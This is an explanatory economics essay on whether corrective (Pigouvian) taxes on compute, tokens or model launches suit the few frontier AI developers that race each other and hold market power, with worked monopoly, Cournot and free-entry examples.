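# Corrective taxes on AI developers that race and hold market power

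## Corrective taxes and the few firms at the frontier of AI

A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, charges a firm for the harm it does to other people. It is named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, and carbon taxes are a familiar example. Lawmakers and economists now discuss taxing artificial intelligence on similar grounds. The standard theory covers markets where many small firms sell the same product at the same price, but only about five companies build the most capable AI systems, and each is trying to get ahead of the others. It is far from clear that a tax would affect these companies as the theory predicts.

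### Pigou's rule

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), a short primer for the International Monetary Fund, gives pollution as the traditional example. A factory owner weighs the costs and profits of production but leaves out the neighbours' health bills, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay those bills. Pigou's rule sets the tax on each unit of an activity equal to the marginal external damage, which is the harm to others from one more unit.

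Knowledge Problem's blog post *Anatomy of Market Failure I* uses the example of a paper mill that dumps waste in a river and a water-bottling company downstream. The numbers here are invented. The mill is one of hundreds, so it can sell as much paper as it likes at the market price of $100 a tonne but cannot change that price. The first tonne of the day costs $21 to make, and each extra tonne costs $1 more than the one before. The mill makes 80 tonnes, because the 81st would cost $101. But the waste from each tonne adds $30 to the bottler's filtering bill, so the 80th tonne costs $130 in all, while buyers value it at $100. Including the filtering, every tonne after the 50th costs more than it is worth to buyers.

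Now the government charges the mill $30 a tonne. The mill stops at 50 tonnes, where its own cost of $70 plus the tax comes to $100. The mill, the bottler and the treasury together are $465 a day better off. The government needed only the $30 figure to get this result and did not have to know the mill's costs.

What the government taxes matters as much as the rate. Plott (1966), in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, pointed out that Pigou and many later economists put the tax on the product, which is wrong except under rather restrictive conditions. The tax should fall on the smoke itself, or in some cases on the input that makes the smoke. Suppose the mill could clean up all its waste for $10 a tonne. A tax on paper gives it no reason to do so, but with a tax on waste, the mill pays $10 for cleaning to avoid $30 in tax, makes 70 tonnes, and leaves the bottler's water clean.

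The British economist's own treatment was looser than the rule that carries his name. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, which first appeared in 1920, wrote that the state could close the gap between private and social returns with "extraordinary encouragements" or "extraordinary restraints", the most obvious being bounties and taxes. His examples include factory smoke and rabbits that overrun a neighbour's land. He also cared about measurement. One of his footnotes reports a 1918 comparison of washing bills in smoky Manchester and clean Harrogate, which put the extra cost in Manchester at 7½ old pence a week per household, or over £290,000 a year for the city. (That is total damage. To set a tax, someone would still have to work out the damage from one more ton of smoke.)

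The tidier version came later. In *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*, a history of the idea, Medema (2020) found that economists largely ignored externalities for three decades after Pigou's book. When they began to study externalities seriously in the 1950s, they started from a competitive market, where the rule works best, and asked how externalities stop such a market from reaching the best use of resources.

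### What has to be true for the rule to work

The $30 tax came out right because of some facts about the mill that are easy to miss:

- The mill was too small to affect the price of paper. It was a price-taker.
- Someone could measure the harm, and the harm rose and fell with the thing the government taxed.
- The owner cared only about profit, so a dollar of tax weighed as much as a dollar of any other cost.
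- The owner gained nothing from beating another mill. If a rival sold less paper, this mill was no better off.

The price-taking condition gets the most attention in the literature. According to *Environmental taxes in monopolistic competition*, a tax equal to marginal damage is efficient in an "otherwise perfectly-competitive economy". That qualification matters. The paper also analyses an industry with large set-up costs and many differentiated products, where the best tax is strictly lower than the Pigouvian tax.

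### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The research group Epoch AI tracks five of them. The table gives estimates from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of the computing capacity, or compute, each used at the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
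|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals are wide, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is well inside them. Epoch AI estimated that the five firms together probably had access to less than half of global AI compute. They stand out for how much they spend on building models.

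That spending is mostly a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many customers the model attracts. The most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, according to a chart of Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* by the commentator Dror Poleg. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that the final run costs less than the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models that developers pay for first. OpenAI alone has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, though this also covers the cost of serving its users.

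Many of the firms behind the leaders are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, which is a short lead given how much money the leaders spend.

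### A few sellers instead of many

Frontier developers have market power, meaning they can hold price above marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. They need it to stay in business. Competition among many small firms pushes price down to marginal cost, and a developer that charged only that much would never recover what it spent on training.

Cournot competition, named after the French economist Antoine Cournot, is a standard economic model of a market with a few sellers. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price depends on the total. Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units on sale, and each unit costs $10 to make. A single seller would offer 45 units at $55. Two sellers would offer 30 each at $40, and five would offer 15 each at $25. The price approaches $10, with about 90 units on sale, only when the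 number of sellers is very large.

The two-seller outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. If the rival sells 30 units, a firm that also sells 30 makes $900. If it sells 31, the price drops to $39 and it makes $899. It also makes $899 if it sells 29. The same holds for the rival.

A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the players. If the two firms agreed to split the single seller's output, each would make a little over $1,012. But either could then gain by secretly selling more, so the agreement tends to fail unless someone enforces it.

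AI companies don't fit the model neatly because they post prices and sell products that differ from one another. But they have to secure compute well in advance, which is a lot like choosing a quantity. As in the model, output in any market with few sellers is already below the competitive level before any tax. A tax lowers it further, and some of the lost output was worth having. James Buchanan made this objection to Pigou's rule in 1969 for the case of a single seller.

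### The harm, and why it is hard to price

The external harm at issue in a race is catastrophe, rather than the higher electricity bills that data centres cause for their neighbours or the jobs that people may lose to AI. The catastrophe could be an accident in which people lose control of an AI system, or deliberate misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts both as potential externalities. Developers keep the gains from frontier work, while society and future generations bear most of the risk. A catastrophe would also hurt a developer's staff and shareholders, but the company can lose at most everything it owns, and the damage could be far larger.

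Helbling notes that a landlord can sometimes pay a polluter to cut back, an idea that the economist Ronald Coase set out in 1960. This works when bargaining costs are low and everyone knows the facts. A similar deal between AI developers and the people at risk would be hard to reach, because those people number in the billions, some are not yet born, and nobody knows the facts. A tax therefore looks like the more natural tool.

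The damage that the tax should reflect is hard to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe would cost outsiders $10 trillion. If releasing a model raises the probability of catastrophe by one in ten thousand, the expected damage is $1 billion. If the increase is one in a million, it is $10 million. No one can currently tell which of those probabilities is right for a given model, so the correct tax is uncertain by a factor of at least a hundred. People could compare laundry bills to estimate some of the damage from Manchester's smoke, but Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic risk inherently speculative.

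A government also can't tax the harm from AI development directly, as it can tax smoke. It would have to tax something it can observe, such as compute, electricity, the volume of text that models process or the company's profits. Compute is probably the closest of these to a polluting input, though not very close. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and serving users, and some research compute goes to making models safer. A flat tax on compute would fall on all these uses alike, which is Plott's problem again.

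Research also has benefits that spill over to others. Pigou contrasted scientific research with smoke, treating it as the most important example of work whose value its investors cannot collect. The logic that supports taxing smoke also supports subsidizing research. Someone who thinks AI research will cure diseases, and that the risk of catastrophe is tiny, could accept Pigou's reasoning and conclude that AI research should be subsidized rather than taxed.

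### Motives beyond profit, and the wish to win

Frontier developers want money, as the mill's owner did, but they also talk about other goals. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, wrote that they look at AI development through commercial, national and human lenses, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems for their security. They present this as a reason to keep building. Companies have an interest in describing themselves this way, so it would be a mistake to take it entirely at face value. But if it is partly true, the prize for winning also includes something non-monetary, whether mission, prestige or national advantage, and a tax cannot take a share of that as it can of profits.

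The wish to beat rivals is a bigger departure from the textbook. Pigou described something similar in advertising by a few large sellers. He argued that if two rivals spend equally to lure each other's customers, their spending may cancel out and leave the industry where it would have been without it. He compared the private payoff to that of spending on national armaments, and suggested that the state might tax this kind of advertising if officials could tell it apart from the useful kind. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a developer that comes second still has a useful product to sell, but Pigou's concern applies to spending that serves only to get there first.

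China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This gap is consistent with a first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share that comes from releasing first. But it is weak evidence for one, because the Chinese firms also sell in different markets and give many of their models away. Developers' beliefs about the advantage matter more for predicting their behavior than its true size does.

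Some frontier AI firms say they would like to slow down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's position in September. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in late November Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up in capability. OpenAI was tripling its compute budget that year, though.

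This is consistent with a Nash equilibrium, in which each developer might prefer that everyone slow down but would lose by slowing down alone. The two sellers who would both earn more by holding back are in the same position. One could also call it hypocrisy, or a front-runner's attempt to freeze the race while it is ahead. If the developers are in such an equilibrium, a tax has an attraction for them that it never had for the paper mill, because it applies to all of them at once, or at least to all those within one government's reach.

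Whether the tax would work depends on three things. The first is whether it slows the race, since developers might pay it and continue at the same speed. The second is whether a tax that slows the race also makes it safer. A developer that has to pay more for compute might take more time over a model, or it might cut spending on safety testing. The third is who leads afterwards. Followers were only months behind in 2026, and many of them are in countries that might not levy the tax.

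## Taxing a monopolist that causes harm

The paper mill was a price-taker, but in 1969 the American economist James Buchanan objected to applying Pigou's rule to a monopolist, a firm with no rivals. A monopolist makes too little even before the tax, so Buchanan argued that the goods lost to a tax equal to the full damage may be worth more than the harm avoided. He thought such a tax belonged only in "situations of competition", a phrase quoted in Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*

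### A worked example

Suppose a firm is the only seller of a product, and the price in dollars is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units it sells. Each unit costs $20 to make and does d dollars of harm to outsiders. The firm cannot make the product less harmful, so the harm falls only if it sells less.

To sell one more unit, the firm must lower its price on every unit. Its marginal revenue, the extra income from one more unit, is therefore 100 − 2Q, which is less than the price. The firm expands until marginal revenue falls to its cost of $20 a unit, so it sells 40 units at a price of $60. A tax of t dollars a unit raises the firm's cost to 20 + t and reduces its sales to 40 − t/2 units.

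Welfare is the product's value to its buyers, minus the cost of making it and the harm it causes. Here it equals (80 − d)Q − Q²/2. The tax does not appear in the formula because the treasury receives whatever the firm pays.

If each unit causes $20 of harm, welfare is $1,600 without a tax. With a tax of $20 a unit, the firm sells 30 units at $70 each and welfare falls to $1,350. The tax prevents the sale of ten units that buyers valued at $60 to $70 each and that would have cost only $40 each to produce, including the harm.

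To get the best result, the government would have to subsidize the firm instead of taxing it. Buyers value the first 60 units at $40 or more, so the firm should sell 60. It will do that only with a subsidy of $40 a unit, which costs the treasury $2,400 and raises the firm's profit from $1,600 to $3,600. The harm to outsiders also rises by half. It is hard to imagine a government doing this, so in practice Buchanan's advice amounts to taxing a monopolist lightly or not at all.

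When the harm is $60, the untaxed firm still sells 40 units, but the net loss from the second 20 cancels the net gain from the first 20, so welfare is zero. A tax of $60 cuts output to 10 units and raises welfare to $150. A tax of $40 does better, cutting output to 20 units and raising welfare to $200.

| Harm per unit | Welfare with no tax | Welfare with tax equal to harm | Best tax | Welfare with best tax |
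|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1,600 | $1,350 | −$40 (a subsidy) | $1,800 |
| $40 | $800 | $600 | $0 | $800 |
| $50 | $400 | $337.50 | $20 | $450 |
| $60 | $0 | $150 | $40 | $200 |
| $80 | −$800 | $0 | $80 | $0 |

The full tax does worse than no tax whenever the harm is below about $53. (Welfare is 40(80 − d) − 800 without a tax and 3(80 − d)²/8 with the full tax, and these are equal at d = 53⅓.) A smaller tax would still help at a harm of $50, but below $40 every tax makes things worse. At exactly $40, the firm sells the right amount without a tax, because the extra sales it makes by ignoring the harm are offset by the sales it gives up to keep the price high.

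The $40 threshold is the firm's price-cost margin, the gap between the untaxed price of $60 and the cost of $20, and this margin matters more generally. According to *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets*, the economists Asch and Seneca had shown that charging a monopolist for all its external cost can raise or lower welfare, depending mainly on how large that cost is relative to the margin. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, similarly found that a corrective tax on a monopolist can still be useful if the monopoly distortion is small.

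### The best tax on a monopolist

The best tax in the table is a second-best tax, meaning the best available rate when the government cannot remove another distortion, in this case market power. Andy Barnett published a general rule for setting it in 1980, building on work by Dwight Lee, and the simplest version takes a few lines to derive.

Write ε for the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. It is a negative number, so the formulas use its absolute value, |ε|. A monopolist's marginal revenue is P − P/|ε|. The firm sets this equal to its marginal cost c plus the tax:

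P − P/|ε| = c + t

Society is best off when the price equals the full cost of one more unit, including the marginal external damage:

P = c + d

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Barnett's rule:

t = d − P/|ε|

So the government starts from Pigou's rate and subtracts the amount by which the monopolist's price exceeds its cost. When customers can easily do without the product, |ε| is large, the firm has little power over price, and the correction is small. With a harm of $60, the best output in the example is 20 units at $80. Raising that price by 1%, or 80 cents, would cut sales by 0.8 of a unit, or 4%, so |ε| is 4. The correction is $80/4 = $20, and the tax is $60 − $20 = $40, as in the table.

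Officials need much more information to apply this rule than to apply Pigou's. Besides the damage, they need the elasticity at the output that the tax will bring about, which nobody has observed yet. If they used the untaxed output of 40 units instead, they would get an elasticity of 1.5, a correction of $40 and a tax of only $20. They could measure again each time the firm adjusted, which would raise the tax to $30, then $35, and so on towards $40. This works with a straight-line demand curve that doesn't shift. In a market where the product changes every few months, it's not clear it would work at all.

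A single seller is the extreme case. With several sellers, the price is usually closer to cost, so the correction for market power is smaller. *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (Requate, 2005) surveys many of the variations.

### Cleaning up instead of cutting back

The example strongly favors Buchanan's argument because the firm in it can reduce the harm only by selling less. Plott's point about taxing the smoke instead of the product matters even more for a monopolist than for the mill.

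Suppose the firm can remove the $20 of harm from each unit by spending $4 on cleaning. Under a $20 tax on output, it pollutes as before but sells only 30 units, and welfare is $1,350. Under a $20 charge on the harm, it cleans, which raises its cost to $24 a unit, and it sells 38 units at $62. Welfare is then $2,166, compared with $1,600 with no tax or charge. Cleaning the original 40 units would raise welfare by $640, but selling two fewer units lowers it by $74.

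Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied this way to Buchanan in 1984. Using representative values for costs and elasticities, they estimated that the gains from cleaner production would usually far exceed the losses from lower output. They thought regulators could reasonably charge Pigou's full rate and ignore the monopoly.

Barnett's rule has a more general form that shows why, which Simpson, in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly*, gives for firms that can clean up:

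tax = marginal damage − (price − marginal cost) × (change in output per unit change in harm)

Marginal cost here includes the tax. In the example without cleaning, the firm had to cut output by one unit to remove each unit of harm, so the last term was 1 and the correction applied in full. If a firm responds to the tax mostly by cleaning, and loses only a tenth of a unit of output for each unit of harm removed, the correction is a tenth as large.

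But the reply depends on cleaning being cheap. If removing the $20 harm cost the firm $16 a unit, the firm would still clean to avoid the charge, and welfare would be $1,536, a little lower than with no charge. In this example, the charge raises welfare only if cleaning costs less than about $14.70 a unit.

In principle a government can correct both the harm and the monopolist's underproduction by taxing the harm and subsidizing output. Economists have traditionally assumed that environmental regulators can't subsidize the firms they police. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013) point out in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* that policy has since moved a little toward such subsidies. Sweden refunds the revenue from one emissions tax to the industries that paid it, according to how much energy they use, and California and Europe have given some industries free pollution permits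 in proportion to their output. These schemes mainly exist to protect local firms from foreign competition, but they reward production as a subsidy would.

Simpson concluded that the Pigouvian rate might be the best rule in practice, because the best tax is above the damage in some models and below it in others, and it is nearly impossible to find out which model fits a given industry.

### Cement and soft drinks

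Fowlie and colleagues examined Buchanan's argument in the cement industry, where producers have market power and emit a lot of carbon dioxide. Cement is heavy and cheap, so most of it travels less than 110 miles, and a regional market may have only a few sellers. Making a ton of cement costs about $40 and emits close to a ton of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $20 a ton would raise a producer's running costs by about half.

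The study used 25 years of data on American producers to estimate a model of how they behave. In the model, firms in each region decide whether to enter the market, close down or change their capacity, and then how much cement to sell. No carbon price applied to the industry in those years, so the researchers simulated one. They compared four policies:

- a carbon tax (or an auction of permits, which has the same effect in the model)
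- free permits based on past production
- free permits in proportion to current production
- a carbon tax with a matching tax on imports

According to the Microeconomic Insights article on the published version, all four policies made society worse off when a ton of carbon dioxide did less than $40 of damage and the carbon price matched that damage. The plain carbon tax caused the largest loss, $18 billion at a carbon price of $30. If the damage was $45 a ton, the best tax was $15 in inland markets and $5 on the coasts.

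Most of the loss comes from changes over many years. Taxed producers invest less and some close, which leaves the remaining plants in fewer hands. In the 2013 draft, a carbon price of $21 did almost no harm to welfare when every firm's capacity was held fixed. A one-period calculation like the $20 example above would miss this effect.

Coastal markets have a second problem, because foreign cement arrives by ship and its makers don't pay the tax. A matching tax on imports raises the best coastal rate from $5 to $25. Few imports reach inland markets, so most of the gap between $45 and $15 there presumably comes from market power. This correction is much larger than Oates and Strassmann led regulators to expect.

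This result does not hold in general, though, and the model's omissions bias it against the tax. It leaves out switching to cleaner fuels and capturing the carbon, because producers in the data had done neither. Fowlie and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the cost of regulation. The model also leaves out soot and sulphur from the same kilns, so it probably understates the benefits of cutting production. Even with these omissions, the published paper, *Market-based emissions regulation and industry dynamics* (2016), reports in its abstract that well-designed policies raise welfare "when damages from carbon emissions are high".

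Soft drinks give a milder result. O'Connell and Smith (2024), in *Optimal Sin Taxation and Market Power*, estimated a model of the British drinks market and used it to calculate the best tax on sugary drinks. Sellers' margins lowered the best rate, as Barnett's rule predicts. A tax set without considering market power would still have raised welfare, but by 40% less than the best rate. They also found that concern for equality pushes the rate part of the way back up, because the profits lost to the tax would have gone mainly to rich people. The same is presumably true of AI companies' profits.

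### Small harms and large ones in AI

Developers sell access to their models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A tax on tokens is the closest AI equivalent of a tax on the monopolist's output. Buchanan's objection is stronger the further the price of a token is above the cost of producing it.

The evidence on this is thin and mixed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate of just above one for the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models. A monopolist facing an elasticity of 1.1 would charge 11 times its marginal cost, and Barnett's correction would be about nine-tenths of the price. Nearly any tax on tokens would then be a mistake unless the harm per token was almost as large as the price. But the estimate comes from open-weight models that several companies host at different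 prices, so it is weak evidence about the demand for one developer's closed model.

Some signs also suggest that developers are not behaving like Buchanan's monopolist. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge software developers a flat price per token, and that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by about 90% in its first 16 months on the market. It interprets this as firms putting growth ahead of short-term profit. Falling costs could also explain much of the price drop. But if developers are holding prices down to win customers, they are not restricting output much, and the correction should be based on their actual margin, which would be smaller than a monopolist's.

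O'Connell and Smith showed in *Corrective Tax Design and Market Power* that the best tax also depends on how much market power the sellers of untaxed alternatives have. If those sellers charge well above cost, people buy too little from them before the tax, so switching to them does some good. Switching to open-weight models probably brings little of this benefit, because anyone with the hardware can host them and competition keeps the price low.

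Buchanan's objection is strongest for small, everyday harms, such as air pollution from generating a model's electricity. In the worked example, if the harm is $1 a unit and the tax is also $1, the firm sells half a unit less. That prevents 50 cents of harm, but buyers and the firm together lose about $20 of value. The tax therefore reduces total welfare, though by less than 1%. A government worried about the pollution would do better to tax the power plant's emissions, because the plant can clean them up and the price of tokens would hardly change.

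Catastrophic risk is different because the expected damage may be much larger than the margin and may not depend on how many tokens the developer sells. Selling 10% fewer tokens won't cut the risk by 10% if the danger is that a model escapes human control, or that one person uses it to make a biological weapon.

Suppose the same monopolist's product does no harm per unit, but launching it at all causes an expected $600 of damage. A tax of $20 a unit raises $600 and cuts sales from 40 units to 30. The lost sales would have been worth $450 to buyers and the firm, and the expected damage is still $600. If the government instead charges a one-off fee of $600 for the launch, the firm has no reason to change its price. It still sells 40 units, and it launches only if its $1,600 profit is larger than the fee.

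A one-off fee can still be too high. The launch also gives buyers $800 of value beyond what they pay, which the firm doesn't count. Society gains from the launch as long as the expected damage is below $2,400, but a firm that has to pay for all the damage won't launch once the expected damage exceeds $1,600. Between those two amounts, the fee blocks a launch that would benefit society, so Buchanan's problem remains.

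For a frontier model, the range of risks over which market power leads to the wrong decision might be quite narrow. Suppose a model would earn its developer $20 billion over its lifetime and leave customers $10 billion better off, and a catastrophe would cost outsiders $10 trillion. If the fee equals the expected damage, the developer holds the model back when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%, but it should do so only above 0.3%. Market power changes the decision only between these figures. At a risk of 1%, the expected damage is $100 billion, so the developer should hold the model back even when customers' gains are counted. At one in a million, the fee is $10 million, which is too small to affect the decision.

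These numbers are invented, and they are for a developer that has no rivals and cares only about money. They suggest that the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred, matters far more than the monopoly correction. When a government proposes a heavy tax on AI, someone who puts the risk at one in a million has good reason to worry about Buchanan's objection, but someone who puts it at one in a hundred has little.

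A tax on compute falls between the tax on tokens and the launch fee. OpenAI uses roughly half its compute to serve customers, and a tax on that half raises the cost of every token, so Buchanan's objection applies. The other half goes to research, and a tax on it works more like a fixed cost, with no direct effect on the price once the model exists. A government that mainly wanted to reduce catastrophic risk could exempt the compute that serves customers. It would then have to stop developers from reporting research compute as compute for customers, and it would lose whatever effect the tax had on misuse, which probably grows with the number of users.

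## Taxing several competitors when new firms can enter

In the monopoly example, where each unit caused $20 of harm, the best policy was a $40 subsidy. The correction for market power is smaller when there are about five leading sellers, as in frontier AI. A tax can also change the number of firms, an effect missing from the monopoly example.

### Dividing the correction by the number of firms

Keep the same market, with a price of P = 100 − Q, a cost of $20 a unit and $20 of harm a unit, but let n identical firms compete in the Cournot way. If each firm sells q units, the $1 price drop from an extra unit costs it only q dollars, so its marginal revenue is P − q. It expands until

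P − q = 20 + t

Since P = 100 − nq, each firm sells (80 − t)/(n + 1) units. The best total is still 60 units, whoever makes them. Setting n(80 − t)/(n + 1) equal to 60 gives

t = 20 − 60/n

The $60 correction is for a monopolist. With n firms, it shrinks to 1/n of that, and Barnett's rule becomes t = d − P/(n|ε|).

| Firms | Units sold with no tax | Correction for market power | Best tax |
|---|---|---|---|
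| 1 | 40 | $60 | −$40 |
| 2 | 53.3 | $30 | −$10 |
| 3 | 60 | $20 | $0 |
| 4 | 64 | $15 | $5 |
| 5 | 66.7 | $12 | $8 |
| 10 | 72.7 | $6 | $14 |

Buchanan's objection weakens quickly as the number of firms grows, but it still holds with five. Charging five firms the full $20 tax would reduce welfare from $1,778 to $1,750, a much smaller loss than the $250 under monopoly.

### Letting firms come and go

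So far the number of firms has been fixed, but a tax reduces profits, so over time some firms may leave or decide not to start. Economists often assume free entry, meaning that firms join a market until the next one would make no profit. Suppose each firm in the example must pay $100 to set up, however much it sells.

1. A firm sells until P − q = 20 + t, so it earns q dollars on each unit after paying its cost and the tax. On q units it earns q².
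2. Firms keep entering until q² has fallen to the $100 set-up cost. Each firm then sells 10 units, whatever the tax is.
3. The price is therefore 30 + t, total sales are 70 − t, and there are 7 − t/10 firms.

With no tax, seven firms sell 70 units at $30. With a tax of $20, five firms sell 50 units at $50.

Each unit costs society $50, made up of $20 to make it, $10 for its share of the set-up cost, and $20 in harm. Buyers should get every unit they value at $50 or more, which is 50 units. A $20 tax achieves this and raises welfare from $1,050 to $1,250, more than any other rate would. So the best tax equals the full damage, as in Pigou's rule, even though every firm still has market power.

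The correction disappears because the gap between price and cost now covers the cost of setting up. Xu and Lee (2018), in *Environmental policies with excess burden of taxation in free-entry mixed markets*, explain this with two effects. A tax makes each firm sell less, but it also leaves each firm with fewer rivals, which makes it sell more. The two effects cancel, so the tax only reduces the number of firms.

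There were also too many firms to begin with. The seventh firm sells 10 units, but about 8.6 of them come from its six rivals, so total sales rise by only 1.4 units. Even before counting the harm, those 1.4 units are worth only about $15 more than they cost to make, and the firm spent $100 to set up. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this loss of rivals' sales business stealing. They show that too many firms tend to enter when firms sell the same product above marginal cost and each newcomer causes the others to sell less. In their linear example, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and the numbers used here give the same result if the product does no harm. The excess entry wastes only about 8% of the value the market could create.

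The calculation also allows fractional numbers of firms, such as 4.7, as most of this literature does. This simplification matters when there are only a handful of firms. At a tax of exactly $20, the fifth firm just breaks even. If the tax rises by one cent, that firm leaves, the other four expand to 12 units each, and welfare jumps to about $1,328, because the market saves a $100 set-up cost and loses only two units. *Environmental Policy When Market Structure and Plant Locations are Endogenous* (1993) found similar jumps in a model with two firms, where a small policy change could make a firm open or close a plant and sharply change a region's pollution and welfare.

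### Taxes above and below the damage

The $20 answer depends on a straight-line demand curve. Lee (1999), in *Optimal Taxation for Polluting Oligopolists with Endogenous Market Structure*, showed that the best tax under free entry can be below, equal to or above the damage, depending on the curvature of demand.

When demand is curved, a tax changes the size of each firm, which moves the best rate away from the damage. A firm's margin depends on how steep the demand curve is, so where the curve is flatter, the firm has to sell more to cover its $100 set-up cost. A concave demand curve gets flatter as the price rises. When a tax raises the price, the surviving firms therefore grow and set-up costs per unit fall. This extra benefit puts the best rate above the damage. With a convex curve, the tax shrinks each firm, and the best rate is below the damage.

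The best tax can differ between two demand curves that pass through the same point as before, 50 units at $50, with the same slope there. It is about $25 for the concave curve P = 75 − Q²/100 and about $15 for the convex curve P = 50 − 50 ln(Q/50). A government would struggle to tell from sales data which curve it faces.

The best tax can also be higher than the damage when cleaning up is a fixed cost. Suppose firms respond to a tax on harm by buying better filters, which cost the same however much the firms produce. Each firm then has to sell more to pay for its filter, so a higher tax again leaves fewer and larger firms. Some AI safety work is also a fixed cost, since a developer can test a model once before release however many customers it will have.

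Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas (1995), in *Environmental-Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market-Structure*, pointed out early that the best tax on polluting oligopolists could exceed the damage from their pollution, "contrary to what is expected under imperfect competition". In their model, the government sets the tax, then firms decide whether to enter and compete. The tax can exceed the damage because it has to address both pollution and the entry of too many firms.

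### Adding a licence fee

A regulator could add a licence fee to the tax to limit entry, as Mankiw and Whinston suggest. The discussion paper *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* reports that a licence fee combined with an emission tax set below the damage can do better than a single tax set above it.

In the example, the fee is a flat payment to the government, so it makes entry less attractive but doesn't affect how much a firm sells once it has entered. The tax can then be set to bring total output to 60 units. Each fee in the table is set so that the firms just break even.

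| Policy | Firms | Tax per unit | Licence fee | Units sold | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | $0 | $0 | 70 | $1,050 |
| Tax alone | 5 | $20 | $0 | 50 | $1,250 |
| Tax and fee | 5 | $8 | $44 | 60 | $1,300 |
| Tax and fee | 4 | $5 | $125 | 60 | $1,400 |
| Fee alone | 3 | $0 | $300 | 60 | $1,500 |

The last three rows use the tax rates from the rule for a fixed number of firms. That rule's discount for market power is correct again once the fee controls entry.

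Extending the table to a single firm, with a $40 subsidy and a $3,500 fee, gives $1,700. I would not read much into that. The model assumes identical firms, identical products, and a government that knows everyone's costs, so having very few firms is bound to come out best.

### One tax, two targets

In *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, Dennis Carlton and Glenn Loury (1980) found a related problem that does not depend on market power. They studied small price-taking firms with free entry. In the long run, each such firm produces at the scale that minimizes its average cost. A tax per unit of output raises average cost by the same amount at every scale, so it changes the number of firms but not their size.

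A tax on output is enough if the harm depends only on total output. But starting up a steel furnace may cause the same pollution however much steel it makes. Fewer furnaces making more steel each would then be better, and a tax on steel alone can't bring that about. Carlton and Loury show that adding a lump-sum charge or subsidy for each firm can always produce the best number and size of firms. A firm pays the charge if its average damage per unit falls as it grows, and receives the subsidy if that average rises. If a firm's damage doesn't depend on what other firms do, its tax plus the charge, or minus the subsidy, equals that damage.

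They also proposed paying the subsidy by exempting part of each firm's output from the tax. If the government simply handed out the money, firms might collect it and produce nothing. If a firm's damage grows with the square of its output, the right exemption is half of its output.

Taxing the smoke instead of the steel may avoid the problem, because the furnace's owner would also pay for the start-up smoke. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, found that a tax on the effluent itself is efficient when small firms can enter and leave freely, whereas a uniform pollution standard leads to too many firms and too much pollution.

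The distinction matters a lot when harm comes with each firm rather than each unit. Go back to the Cournot example, but suppose that a unit does no harm and each firm that sets up causes $300 of expected damage. With no policy, seven firms enter and welfare is $350. The best tax on output is $30, which leaves four firms selling 10 units each and raises welfare to $800. A licence fee of $300 leaves three firms selling 20 units each, and welfare is $1,800. (A slightly larger fee would keep out the third firm as well and raise welfare to about $2,044, because business stealing is still a problem.)

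### When the firms are not alike

The models so far assume identical firms. Simpson found that when two Cournot firms differ, the best tax can exceed the damage even without entry, because it can shift production to the more efficient firm.

Suppose that two firms sell in the same market at a cost of $20 a unit, and one of them also causes $20 of harm per unit. If only the harmful firm is taxed, at $20 a unit to match the harm, the clean firm sells about 33 units and the harmful one about 13, at a price of $53. Each further $3 of tax then cuts the harmful firm's sales by two units and raises the clean firm's by one. After subtracting production cost and harm, the two lost units were worth about $13 each, while the extra one is worth $33. Raising the tax therefore continues to benefit society until the tax reaches $40, twice the harm, when the harmful firm stops selling.

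This works because the clean firm is already more than twice as big as its rival at the $20 tax. If the bigger firm were the harmful one, the best tax would be lower than the damage.

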